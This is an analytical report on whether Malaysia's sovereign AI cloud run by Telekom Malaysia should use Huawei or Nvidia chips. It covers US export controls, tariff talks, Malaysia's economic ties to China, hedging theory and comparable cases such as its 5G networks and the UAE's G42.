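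Malaysia received similar warnings in 2023, when the American and EU envoys wrote to the government as it reviewed its 5G network, which used equipment from the Swedish company Ericsson. The American envoy warned that "untrusted suppliers" would create national security risks, and the EU envoy said that changing the arrangement could put off European investors, according to National Technology News' *US and EU urge caution to Malaysia over 5G review*.

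Malaysia went ahead with a second 5G network, whose operator, U Mobile, planned to use equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Wee told parliament that their products were often 20% to 40% cheaper than Western ones, according to Free Malaysia Today's *No order for U Mobile to drop Huawei after US trade deal* (2025). The United States announced no trade penalty against Malaysia over that network. A national 5G system is at least as important as the sovereign AI project, so this case suggests that Washington might again complain without imposing tariffs.

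India fared worse. In August 2025 Trump added a 25% tariff on Indian goods because India was buying Russian oil, which shows that the United States will sometimes punish a friendly country for what it buys from a rival. But India was spending tens of billions of dollars a year on that oil, far more than a single purchase of $494 million. Trump also imposed the tariff under emergency powers that the Supreme Court has since ruled do not allow tariffs.

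The United States seems unlikely to openly impose a tariff over the Huawei purchase. Doing so would put at risk Malaysian purchases of American goods worth far more than the chips, and it would be hard to reconcile with the US offer to help finance the same project.

The United States could more plausibly penalize Malaysia over Huawei chips without giving them as the reason. A Section 301 action normally takes months of investigation and hearings, but USTR has already done most of that work for Malaysia. American negotiators could decide that Malaysia's commitments were unsatisfactory and set a tariff rate nearer 25% than 18%, and Malaysia would find it hard to prove the connection to Huawei.

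This risk is greater because the government could be choosing a chip supplier during the tariff talks, which Johari expects to last into early 2027. It has little to gain from announcing a Huawei contract before Washington settles the tariff.

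## What does Malaysia depend on China for?

Malaysia depends on China mainly as a supplier. It buys more from China, including parts for its factories, than from any other country, but it sells much more to the United States than to China. Chinese companies also provide cloud services and AI models in Malaysia, and China has technology that could help Malaysia process its rare earths. Beijing could use several of these ties to pressure Malaysia, but losing one sale of Huawei chips would give it little reason to do so.

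### Trade

China has been Malaysia's largest trading partner since 2009. Malaysia's trade with China was 542.2 billion ringgit in 2025, compared with 402.8 billion with Singapore and 365.8 billion with the United States, according to the Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Malaysia External Trade Statistics*. Trade with China rose 35.1% in the first eight months of 2026, to 456.68 billion ringgit, according to Astro Awani's *Hubungan perdagangan Malaysia-China kekal teguh, MATRADE teroka peluang baharu di Linyi*.

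About two-thirds of that trade was imports from China. The table compares China with the United States in the first seven months of 2026, using figures from MITI's *July 2026 Trade Performance* (2026).

| January to July 2026 | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia's exports (billion ringgit) | 127.9 | 206.6 |
| Malaysia's imports (billion ringgit) | 263.7 | 74.7 |
| Malaysia's balance (billion ringgit) | −135.9 | +131.9 |
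| Export growth from a year earlier | 24.3% | 58.3% |
| Import growth from a year earlier | 38.3% | −13.0% |

Malaysia's trade deficit with China was slightly larger than its surplus with the United States. The close match is partly a coincidence, but the two are connected because Malaysian factories turn Chinese parts and materials into finished goods and sell some of them to Americans. If Chinese supplies stopped, Malaysia's exports to the United States would fall.

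China supplied about 27% of Malaysia's imports in those seven months and accounted for about 44% of their growth. The main imports from China are electronics, machinery and chemicals. China was only Malaysia's third-largest export market. MITI attributed the growth in exports there to electronics, metal ores and scrap, liquefied natural gas, palm oil products and scientific equipment.

Some of the trade is in goods that Malaysia neither makes nor uses. Re-exports, which leave the country without substantial processing, rose 25.1% in 2025 to 366.8 billion ringgit, while exports of Malaysia's own goods rose only 2.2%. Re-exporting is legal if the paperwork gives the true origin, but the US government worries that Chinese goods avoid American tariffs by passing through Southeast Asia. In May 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, took over issuing all certificates of origin for shipments to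 the United States.

### Investment

The United States leads in new investment. Malaysia approved 60.0 billion ringgit of investment from the United States and 38.6 billion from China in the first nine months of 2026, according to Astro Awani's *Malaysia catat RM350.4 bilion pelaburan diluluskan pada sembilan bulan pertama 2026*. China's share was 18% of all approved foreign investment and about 19 times the size of the sovereign AI budget.

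China can lead in trade and trail in investment because the two figures measure different things. Trade figures count goods that cross the border, so a factory's regular orders of Chinese parts add up over a year. Approved investment figures count plans for buildings and equipment, so a few large data centers can change the ranking.

The ranking of foreign investors has changed quickly. Japan came first in the first quarter of 2026 with 21.5 billion ringgit in approved investments, while China and the United States tied at 10.1 billion each, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia's approved investments ease 0.2 pct to 22.83 bln USD in Q1* (2026). Over the next six months, Malaysia approved almost 50 billion ringgit of investment from the United States and less than 3 billion from Japan. In the first nine months of 2025, the American total was only 11.3 billion.

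Official figures may also understate Chinese investment. DayOne, which grew out of China's GDS, is based in Singapore, so its projects could appear in Singapore's total of 38.5 billion ringgit for the nine months.

Chinese companies also play a large role in some established industries. The carmaker Geely has owned 49.9% of Proton, Malaysia's first national car company, since 2017, and many of Proton's newer models use Geely designs. Replacing Geely would be much harder for Proton than finding another chip supplier would be for the government.

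### Xi's visit and the South China Sea

Xi Jinping, China's leader, visited Malaysia from April 15 to 17, 2025, two weeks after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world. Xi urged countries in the region to resist tariffs and the breaking of supply chains. The two governments exchanged 31 agreements, including some on AI and the digital economy. Most were memorandums of understanding. They made it easier for ministries and companies to work together but did not commit Malaysia to buying Chinese AI chips.

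A trade conference in Linyi, in China's Shandong province, drew 131 Malaysian delegates in October 2026. Malaysia's trade commissioner in Beijing, Niqman Rafaee M. Sahar, encouraged investment in electronics, advanced manufacturing and digital services there, Astro Awani reported. Malaysia's trade with Shandong was worth $31.9 billion in 2025, roughly a quarter of its trade with China.

China's claims in the South China Sea limit how far Malaysia trusts it. They cover most of the sea, including waters off the Malaysian states of Sabah and Sarawak where Malaysia has exclusive rights to oil and gas under international law. Chinese coast guard ships regularly patrol near the Luconia Shoals, about 150 kilometers from Sarawak. In 2021 Malaysia sent fighter jets to meet 16 Chinese military aircraft off the Sarawak coast and summoned China's ambassador.

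In 2024 a Philippine newspaper published a leaked Chinese diplomatic note demanding that Malaysia stop its oil and gas work near the shoals. Anwar replied that Malaysia was operating in its own waters and would continue. He also said Malaysia did not want to provoke China, which he called a great friend.

Malaysia usually handles its maritime dispute with China in private and keeps it separate from trade. China even buys liquefied natural gas from Malaysia, whose main export plant, in Sarawak, uses gas from offshore fields. Keeping the dispute separate from the sovereign AI project would be harder, because military and intelligence files in that system could include Malaysia's information about Chinese ships. This gives security officials a particular reason to be wary of a Chinese supplier.

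### Chinese technology already in use

On April 11, 2025, four days before Xi arrived, Huawei's Malaysian subsidiary signed four memorandums with local companies. One was the agreement with Skyvast to promote Ascend chips. News Hub Asia's *Huawei Malaysia forms AI collaborations with local players*, a Huawei press release, describes the others:

- **Online shopping:** TOGL would develop an AI-based shopping and loyalty platform with Huawei.
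- **Logistics:** Tiong Nam would use Huawei's cloud and AI computing in its warehouses.
- **Government services:** HeiTech Padu and MyEG would explore AI for immigration and transportation services, with Huawei providing the cloud and AI tools.

The agreement on government services is the closest to the sovereign AI project, because immigration systems hold sensitive personal data. But the companies agreed only to "explore" such services, and the press release does not show that any agency bought one.

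In 2025 Huawei also promised to train 30,000 Malaysians in AI over three years. People who learn on Huawei's tools may later prefer to work with them. American companies do the same on a larger scale. Microsoft promised in 2024 to train 200,000 people in Malaysia in AI.

Malaysian businesses can choose among several Chinese cloud providers. Alibaba opened its first data center in the country in 2017 and its third in 2025, and Tencent is preparing its first cloud region there. These companies compete with one another and with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so an ordinary business does not need Huawei for cloud computing.

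Chinese AI models create less dependence than Chinese chips or cloud services. DeepSeek publishes the parameters of its main models, so a Malaysian company can download one and run it on its own computers. MyEG, now called Zetrix AI, used DeepSeek's technology to develop an assistant for Muslim users. If DeepSeek withdrew support, companies could keep running the copies they had, including on Nvidia chips. They would lose future improvements, but they could switch to another downloadable model more easily than they could replace a data center's AI chips.

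TM has continued to add Chinese partners. In November 2026 it made separate agreements with two Chinese companies to develop and sell robotics services, according to Tanner's *Telekom Malaysia expands digital ambitions into robotics*. Under one agreement, TM will be the only provider in Malaysia of a "sovereign" robotics platform for AgiBot, a robot maker, and will host it on TM's own cloud. As in the AI project, "sovereign" seems to allow foreign technology as long as a Malaysian company runs the service. The agreements don't show which accelerators TM will use for the government.

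### Rare earths

Rare earths are 17 metals with very similar chemistry. Manufacturers use some of them to make strong magnets for electric motors, hard drives and weapons. Malaysia's government estimates that the country has about 16 million tonnes of rare earths in clays that are not significantly radioactive, but companies could probably mine only part of this at a profit.

Getting the metals out of clay and into a magnet takes four main steps:

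1. Workers pump a salt solution into a hillside, where it washes the rare earths out of the clay.
2. They collect the liquid and add chemicals that turn the dissolved metals into a solid mixture.
3. A refinery dissolves the mixture and separates the metals. Because the metals are so similar, each stage separates them only slightly, and the refinery may need hundreds of stages.
4. Other factories turn the separated materials into metals, alloys and magnets.

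Chinese refineries do about 90% of the world's rare earth separation. From January 2024, Malaysia banned exports of raw rare earths to get companies to build refineries and magnet factories in the country. The ban keeps the material in Malaysia but doesn't give the country the skills to process it.

China could provide those skills, but it generally forbids companies to export separation technology. Johari, now the trade minister, said in 2025 that China was willing to help if it could work with state-linked Malaysian companies. In October 2025, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that the two countries were in early talks about a refinery involving Khazanah, Malaysia's sovereign wealth fund.

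Malaysia could also work with Lynas, an Australian company whose rare earth refinery near the Malaysian city of Kuantan is the largest outside China. The refinery mainly processes ore from Australia. In 2025 it began producing separated dysprosium, which helps magnets work at high temperatures. Before then, almost all separated dysprosium came from China. Lynas has also discussed using clay deposits in Malaysia's Kelantan state. Malaysia could therefore develop its rare earths without China, though probably more slowly and with fewer companies competing for the work.

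The United States wants some of the same material. In the October 2025 trade agreement, Malaysia promised not to ban or limit exports of critical minerals and rare earths to the United States. Zafrul Aziz, then the trade minister, said soon afterwards that the ban on exporting raw rare earths would stay. Those positions are compatible only if the promise covers just processed rare earths. The agreement isn't in force, so Malaysia doesn't have to settle the question yet.

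### How has China responded to American pressure on Malaysia?

China put diplomatic pressure on Malaysia over the trade agreement. In November 2025, its Commerce Ministry said it had "grave concerns" about parts of the agreement and had raised them in a meeting with Malaysian officials. The ministry urged Malaysia to consider its own long-term interests but did not announce a penalty.

China mainly criticized Washington for the May 2025 Ascend warning, but it also warned that anyone who carried out the American measures might be breaking Chinese law. That could in principle include a Malaysian company.

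China also objected to the November 2026 chip rule. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it economic coercion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry said China would take countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way," according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). In these statements, neither ministry threatened Malaysia or mentioned the sovereign AI project. Both accused Washington of interfering in China's trade with other countries, and so treated Malaysia more as a victim than as an offender.

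Both statements came on November 17, the day before Johari told data centers to comply with the rule, so they don't show how China views Malaysia's decision to cooperate.

### What could China do if Malaysia rejected Huawei?

If TM chose another system because it was cheaper or faster, Huawei would lose a sale and China some publicity. Companies often lose government contracts, and this one is small compared with the rest of Malaysia's relationship with China. The whole 2 billion ringgit budget equals about a day and a half of Malaysia's imports from China at the rate of the first eight months of 2026.

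In 2021 Malaysia chose Ericsson over Huawei for a 5G contract worth about 11 billion ringgit, and its trade with China grew by about 16% the next year. In May 2025 the government also retracted its announcement about Huawei's AI hardware. Trade and Chinese investment remained high afterwards, so any Chinese retaliation was too small to show in the totals.

A larger dispute in 2018 also ended in a negotiated deal. A new Malaysian government canceled two Chinese-built pipelines worth about $2.3 billion and suspended the East Coast Rail Link, a railway that a Chinese state company was building. Although China had much more at stake than it does in the AI project, it agreed in 2019 to resume the railway at about two-thirds of the original price.

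Beijing has reacted more strongly when a government publicly excluded Chinese companies as a security threat. Sweden barred Huawei and ZTE from its 5G networks in October 2020. The next summer, Chinese state-owned operators gave Sweden's Ericsson about 2% of a large 5G order, down from about 11% a year earlier. Australia excluded Huawei in 2018, but China did not restrict Australian barley, wine and coal until 2020, after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid. That year, China's embassy gave Australian journalists a list of 14 complaints that included the Huawei decision.

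Malaysia would therefore risk more by announcing a ban on Huawei, or by saying it was following American orders, than by choosing another bidder on price and performance. China may care less about this contract than about whether Malaysia adopts American export controls more widely. That would explain why China raised the trade agreement directly with Malaysian officials.

If China wanted to punish Malaysia, it would probably avoid cutting off industrial parts. Malaysia would suffer badly, since China provides more than a quarter of its imports, but Chinese exporters would lose a market that takes roughly 3% of China's exports. Slowing inspections of palm oil or durians would hurt China less, and officials could deny any connection with Huawei. China could also discourage tourists from visiting Malaysia, as it did with South Korea in 2017 during a dispute over an American missile defense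 system.

China could withhold rare earth technology even more easily, because it hasn't committed to providing it. Malaysia might see only that talks had slowed, and would struggle to tell whether the cause was Huawei, the American trade agreement or China's wish to protect its own refineries.

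## Can Malaysia keep using technology from both sides?

Malaysia already uses both American and Chinese technology, and it can probably continue to in most industries. AI accelerators are the hardest case, because the United States controls the supply of the best ones and can attach conditions to each license. It could make Malaysia choose between Nvidia's and Huawei's chips for this project and still leave it free to work with both countries.

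### What a hedging state does

Scholars call Malaysia's policy "hedging," and Kuik Cheng-Chwee, a professor at the National University of Malaysia, has done much of the research on it. In *Explaining Hedging* (2024), Kuik describes it as a way to seek insurance when the stakes are high and the future is uncertain. A hedging state refuses to take sides, builds ties with every major power, and keeps a fallback in case one of those ties fails.

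The alternatives to hedging are balancing, which means allying with one power against another, and bandwagoning, which means accepting a junior role under a strong power for profit or safety. According to Kuik, states balance or bandwagon when they are sure who threatens them or who will protect them, and hedge when they are sure of neither.

Malaysia has tried both alliance and non-alignment. In its first decade it treated China as a threat and relied on an alliance with Britain. It turned to non-alignment after Britain decided to withdraw its forces from the region and the United States told its Asian allies to take more responsibility for their own defense. In 1974 it became the first member of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) to establish official ties with communist China.

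Hedging can look inconsistent because the state deliberately takes actions that offset each other. When Mahathir Mohamad's government suspended Chinese-backed projects in 2018, he offset this by praising China's wider infrastructure program and openly supporting Huawei. Malaysia has close defense ties with the United States but says little about them in public. Kuik calls Malaysia a "light" hedger because it plays down risks and defers to the great powers more often than it defies them.

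Kuik thinks the room for hedging shrinks mainly if the great powers start fighting each other. In *When Hedging Fails*, Korolev argues that hedging gets harder earlier, as soon as great powers begin organizing against each other, and that smaller states then need reliable outside protection and careful leaders. In Korolev's account, Georgia and Ukraine failed at hedging and suffered serious harm, while Malaysia, Vietnam and the Philippines have so far kept their territory and much of their freedom to decide.

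By that standard, losing the choice of one kind of chip would be a small setback. A country can even exclude one power's suppliers from an industry and still hedge. Kuik (2024), in *Southeast Asian Responses to U.S.-China Tech Competition*, found that Vietnam, and to some extent Singapore, kept Chinese suppliers out of their 5G networks but continued to work with China in other areas. Malaysia could likewise buy only Nvidia chips for its national cloud without abandoning neutrality.

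### Why officials call it commercial

Malaysian officials prefer to say that they are neutral and buy technology for economic reasons, and they rarely describe their policy as hedging. In *Hedging through discursive strategies*, Bruni (2026) studied a decade of official statements and found that this language is part of the policy. By treating a purchase as ordinary business, officials try to keep it from becoming a security dispute. When Malaysia signed its chip-design deal with Arm in 2025, Rafizi Ramli, then economy minister, said it was "not some grand geopolitical strategy."

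One person told Bloomberg that the government sees the Huawei decision as "purely commercial," which fits Malaysia's habit of hedging. That description is useful to the government whether or not it is true, because it gives neither the US nor China an obvious reason to take offense and lets officials change their minds later over price. The claim is therefore weak evidence of how the government is making the decision.

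Noor (2025), a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, is more willing to accept Malaysia's claim of neutrality and argues that the country is tilting toward neither side. But Noor adds that Malaysia had to explain its American trade agreement to Beijing, so staying neutral takes effort. According to Fulcrum's *Neutrality by Sector*, Foreign Minister Mohamad Hassan said in 2025 that the space for neutrality was "shrinking," particularly in trade, technology and regional security.

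### The two 5G networks

Malaysia has faced a similar choice before. Huawei entered the country in 2001 and came to dominate its 4G networks, according to The China Story's *Malaysia*. The phone company Maxis named Huawei as its 5G supplier, and Celcom and TM signed provisional agreements with Huawei.

The government then decided to build a single national 5G network and sell capacity on it to all the phone companies. It set up a state company, Digital Nasional Berhad (DNB), to own the network. In 2021 DNB chose Sweden's Ericsson to build it, in a contract that International Intrigue's *The West is worried about Malaysia and 5G* values at $2.5 billion.

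Anwar became prime minister in late 2022 and reviewed the arrangement. In May 2023 his government announced that it would allow a second network once the first reached 80% coverage, so that the two could compete. The same month, news broke that American and EU diplomats had warned Malaysia about the security risks of involving Huawei (Carrozza and Bruni 2023, *China's Digital Silk Road and Malaysia's Technological Neutrality*).

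In September 2023, Anwar said that a second network would allow "more effective participation by Huawei," according to IEEE ComSoc's *Malaysia’s U Mobile signs MoU’s with Huawei and ZTE for 5G network*. He argued that Malaysia should get the best from both the West and the East.

In November 2024 the government gave the second network to U Mobile, which was smaller than its rivals CelcomDigi and Maxis. Analysts warned that Malaysia could lose Western investment because of the choice (BenarNews, *Malaysia could lose Western investments over project with Chinese firm*). In 2025 U Mobile signed memorandums with Huawei for Peninsular Malaysia and with ZTE for Sabah and Sarawak, and Communications Minister Fahmi attended the signing. U Mobile's chief technology officer said that only those two companies, both Chinese, had answered its tender.

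The warnings have not come true so far. Washington imposed no trade penalty and signed a trade agreement with Malaysia a few months later. Approved American investment in Malaysia has risen sharply since. Some projects could have gone elsewhere without being noticed because of the data center boom, but there was no widespread withdrawal of investment.

### Where the comparison fails

The 5G episode shows that Malaysia can ignore an American warning about Huawei with few consequences, but for several reasons it is a poor guide to what would happen with AI chips.

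The United States had much less to withhold in 2023. No large American company sold complete 5G radio networks, so American diplomats mostly recommended Swedish, Finnish and South Korean ones. The leading supplier of accelerators, by contrast, is American, and BIS can refuse a license. BIS had also not warned about using Huawei's 5G equipment in the way it has warned about Ascend chips.

A phone works on either an Ericsson or a Huawei network because both follow the same international standards. AI chips have no such standard, so moving software from Nvidia's CUDA to Huawei's CANN takes a lot of work.

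Malaysia also kept its two 5G networks in separate companies. DNB used Ericsson and U Mobile used the Chinese suppliers, so neither had to explain the other's equipment. But TM would run the whole sovereign AI project, and it already uses equipment from both Huawei and Nvidia. If the US demanded that the two be kept separate, TM alone would have to respond.

### What Egypt and the Emirates got

Egypt's experience suggests that a country's interest in Huawei can lead to a better American offer. When Huawei bid to build AI data centers for the Egyptian government, the US government began assembling a counterbid, according to The Next Web. At least one later account described the outcome as an American win.

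Something similar may have happened in Malaysia. The United States offered to help finance the sovereign cloud ten weeks after Bloomberg reported that Malaysia was leaning toward Huawei. But the offer also came two days after BIS released its new chip rule, so Washington may have meant it partly to make the rule easier to accept, and we can't tell from the timing which mattered more.

A buyer can use this tactic only while the choice is open. It is also safer for Egypt than for Malaysia, which has a large data center industry that needs American chips. If Malaysia bargained too hard, it could irritate the officials who decide on licenses for that industry.

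The United Arab Emirates shows what Washington may ask for in return for large numbers of chips. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, once had close ties to China and used Huawei equipment. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times in December 2023 that G42 could not work with both sides and was phasing out Chinese hardware. The following April, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under an agreement that included security assurances to the US and UAE governments. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved the sale to G42 of chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, about six times as many as Malaysia might buy for the whole project.

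The Emirates split their suppliers by company, with American chips at G42 and Huawei equipment at the phone companies. In 2021 they suspended talks on buying American F-35 fighter jets while Washington was pressing them over Huawei's role in their phone networks, and the phone companies kept using Huawei equipment.

Malaysia would find that arrangement harder to copy, because TM is both the phone company and the AI operator. If BIS demanded that TM remove Huawei equipment as G42 did, the removal could cost TM more than the chips were worth to the company. A new company with its own buildings and staff could run the sovereign cloud instead, but the government would lose some of the benefit of an experienced operator. No published document shows that BIS would demand this of TM.

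### The American export program

In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create a program for exporting complete AI systems. The order describes a package that includes chips, servers, networking and cloud services, along with AI models, security measures and applications for uses such as health care or farming. The program has several steps:

1. A group of companies proposes a package and names the countries or regions it wants to sell to.
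2. The group explains who would build, own and operate the data centers, and what help it wants from the US government.
3. The Commerce Department, consulting other agencies, selects the proposals it will support.
4. Federal agencies can offer those projects loans, loan guarantees and other financing, as well as diplomatic help.

Companies in the program still have to follow export controls and get any required licenses. The government is less likely to refuse a license, though, because it would be blocking a sale it had chosen to promote.

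Malaysia has a public promise of American AI clouds under this policy. They are supposed to come through the White House's "SI Exports Program," which is probably the 2025 program renamed. But no one has published a package for Malaysia that names the companies, chips, price or operator, so officials don't yet have an offer to compare with a Huawei bid.

The $50 million that Washington offered for the sovereign cloud would buy about 16 of Nvidia's 72-chip systems at 2025 prices if all of it went to hardware. Who runs the cloud matters more than the money. An American company selling a complete package would normally want to run the cloud itself, which would bring back the CLOUD Act problem. To avoid that, Malaysia would have to take only the chips and software and leave TM in charge.

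Seer and Tseng's *Courting the “compute neutrals”* discusses how the United States could draw Malaysia and its neighbors away from Chinese AI. For Malaysia's most sensitive files, an offer that let Malaysians run the machines would probably be more persuasive than a larger loan.

### Four options

The government could use Huawei for the whole project, buy American chips under license, run separate Huawei and American systems, or wait. In the table, E marks evidence, such as a published rule, technical specification or past event, and I marks inference.

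| Effect on | Huawei for everything | US chips under license | Separate systems | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data control | TM can run it without an American company (E). Huawei's updates and repairs need close checks (I). | TM can own and run the chips (E). License terms could include inspections (I). | TM can run both (E). It has two suppliers to check (I). | Secret files get no new protection until the system exists (I). |
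| Performance | Slower chips and less familiar software (E) | Faster chips (E) and probably more computing for the money (I) | Between the two, with extra staff costs (I) | Newer chips later, but nothing now (I) |
| US chip supply | BIS warning applies (E). Other Malaysian licenses could slow down (I). | TM needs a license (E). Approval is likely (I). | The warning and the license rule both apply (E). BIS could forbid the combination (I). | The license rule stays (E) and could get stricter (I). |
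| Trade with the US | No public tariff threat over the chips (E), but the most risk in current talks (I) | Could count toward promised purchases (I) | Some risk, depending on the size of the Huawei part (I) | Avoids a new dispute during tariff talks (I) |
| Relations with China | A public success for Huawei (I) | Trade kept growing after Ericsson's 2021 win (E). Little risk if Malaysia cites price (I). | Huawei still gets a government customer (I). | Little reaction likely (I) |

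Using **Huawei for everything** would make the project independent of American licenses, but American companies would struggle to take part and Malaysia would probably lose the $50 million. This would also be a weak hedge, because Malaysia would have no second supplier if Huawei ran short of chips.

**American chips under license** have the opposite weakness, because TM might be unable to get more of them later. In November 2026 Nvidia reportedly told Dell, Supermicro and its other manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia and three neighboring countries, according to Tanner in *Nvidia’s manufacturing partners halt server shipments to SEA*. If that is right, TM could face delays even for a project that Washington supports. But a refused license would mostly block expansion, because chips already installed would keep working. TM could reduce the risk by ordering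 spare parts and all its expected capacity up front.

**Separate systems** would be practical only if TM gave each its own work. The Huawei machines might search and summarize classified files, while the Nvidia machines trained models and served ordinary ministries. TM could train a model on Nvidia chips, then copy its parameters to the Huawei system and run it there once engineers had adapted and tested the software. TM could not easily train one large model on both kinds of chip.

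If TM divided the same $247 million equally between the two suppliers, it could buy 15 Huawei systems and 41 Nvidia systems at 2025 prices. Together they would have about 80% of the computing power of an all-Nvidia purchase, but for a single large training job TM could use only the Nvidia systems, which would have 50%. It would also need spare parts and trained engineers for both kinds of system. A government might accept these drawbacks to have a fallback.

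The Huawei part could be much smaller, perhaps one or two systems for testing. This would put less money at risk, but the legal problem would remain if TM later used the systems for government work, because BIS's exception for testing would not cover them.

Malaysia might also mix suppliers in a different way. According to *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of the Bloomberg report, Anwar's government has encouraged local telecom companies to offer wider AI systems with foreign partners, on top of any physical infrastructure from Huawei. Western companies could in principle supply software for a Huawei system, but the BIS warning would be an obstacle for American ones.

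**Delay** has support from RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, which advised Southeast Asian countries to "play for time" by placating Washington while they diversified their trade. If it waits until the spring of 2027, Malaysia may know its new US tariff and how BIS handles license applications. It could also run the second tender and make Huawei and Nvidia compete on price.

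Waiting is also risky, because American chips could become harder to get. US lawmakers want to add more export controls to the annual defense bill, according to Wen. TM also can't finish designing the data center until it chooses the hardware. Nvidia's 72-chip system uses about 145 kilowatts in one cabinet and needs liquid cooling, while Huawei's 384-chip system is spread over 16 cabinets that average about 35 kilowatts each. TM could still prepare the site, power supply and security rules while it waited. A delay of a few months would probably do little harm, but one of several years would leave Malaysia's secret files without the protection the government says they need.

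### Can the two systems coexist?

Malaysia already uses technology from both sides, which is the best argument that it can keep doing so. TM uses Huawei and Nvidia equipment, the country has an Ericsson 5G network and a Chinese one, and Washington has not punished it for either. In *Assessing Hedging in Trump 2.0*, Kuik (2026) accepts that American pressure has made neutrality harder but argues that hedging is still possible, partly because the powers are not at war and partly because a country can offset leaning toward one power in one sector by leaning toward the other elsewhere.

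The United States also has reasons to tolerate some Chinese technology in Malaysia, because it needs Malaysian chip packaging and wants Malaysia's help against smuggling. Simón and Figiaconi use the term "high-value" hedgers for states whose location or capabilities make them unusually important. Pushing such a state too hard could drive it toward China. On this view, American officials would complain about a small, isolated Huawei system but then accept it, as they did with U Mobile.

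Amalina Anuar, a researcher at the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, makes the best opposing case in the Fulcrum article. Anuar argues that trade and investment totals make Malaysia look more neutral than it is. An industry that depends on one country's tools, designs and customers has already taken a side, and the government won't risk a vital industry to look impartial. Malaysia's chip industry depends on the American side in this way. The article describes the American and Chinese systems for advanced semiconductors as "structurally incompatible."

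Anuar also argues that being needed by the United States brings Malaysia conditions rather than exemptions, and that it will face more of them as it moves from simple packaging into advanced chips. G42 fits this argument, because it wanted the best American chips and concluded that it had to give up Chinese hardware. Free Malaysia Today's opinion article *US-China tech race a challenge for Asean* (2026) goes further and argues that the AI race will be too important for Southeast Asia to avoid choosing sides.

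Kuik and Anuar are partly answering different questions. Kuik asks whether Malaysia as a whole can stay neutral, while Anuar asks how much freedom it has in particular industries. Both could be right if Malaysia stayed neutral overall but had to use American accelerators. For the sovereign AI project, who is right depends on a few facts that are still unknown.

The most important question is whether BIS would license Nvidia chips for a company that also ran Ascend chips. The case of G42, the Emirati company, suggests it might refuse. But G42 was seeking far more chips than TM, and its agreement came before the November rule, so its case doesn't settle what BIS would require of TM. TM's current mix of suppliers isn't a good test either, because TM bought its Nvidia chips before it needed this license.

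It is also unclear whether Washington would enforce its Ascend warning against a friendly government's project. It has punished no foreign buyer so far, but no foreign government is known to have openly bought the chips. Those who think a split is workable see this record as restraint, while their opponents can argue that BIS has not yet had a serious reason to act.

Malaysia promised in the trade agreement to follow US export controls, but it hasn't ratified the agreement. Fulcrum treats the promise as a major loss of neutrality, which it would be if the agreement took effect. For now, the government has more freedom than Fulcrum's argument implies.

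Technically, keeping both depends on how much work it takes to move AI software between the two kinds of chip. If Huawei's tools improve and TM mostly runs existing models, the cost of keeping both could fall to roughly the cost of a second team of engineers. If each new model needs months of adaptation, the Huawei half would fall behind and officials would gradually switch to the Nvidia half. TM could run a trial to find out before the government committed most of the budget, and the BIS exception might cover the trial if its only purpose was to test the chip.
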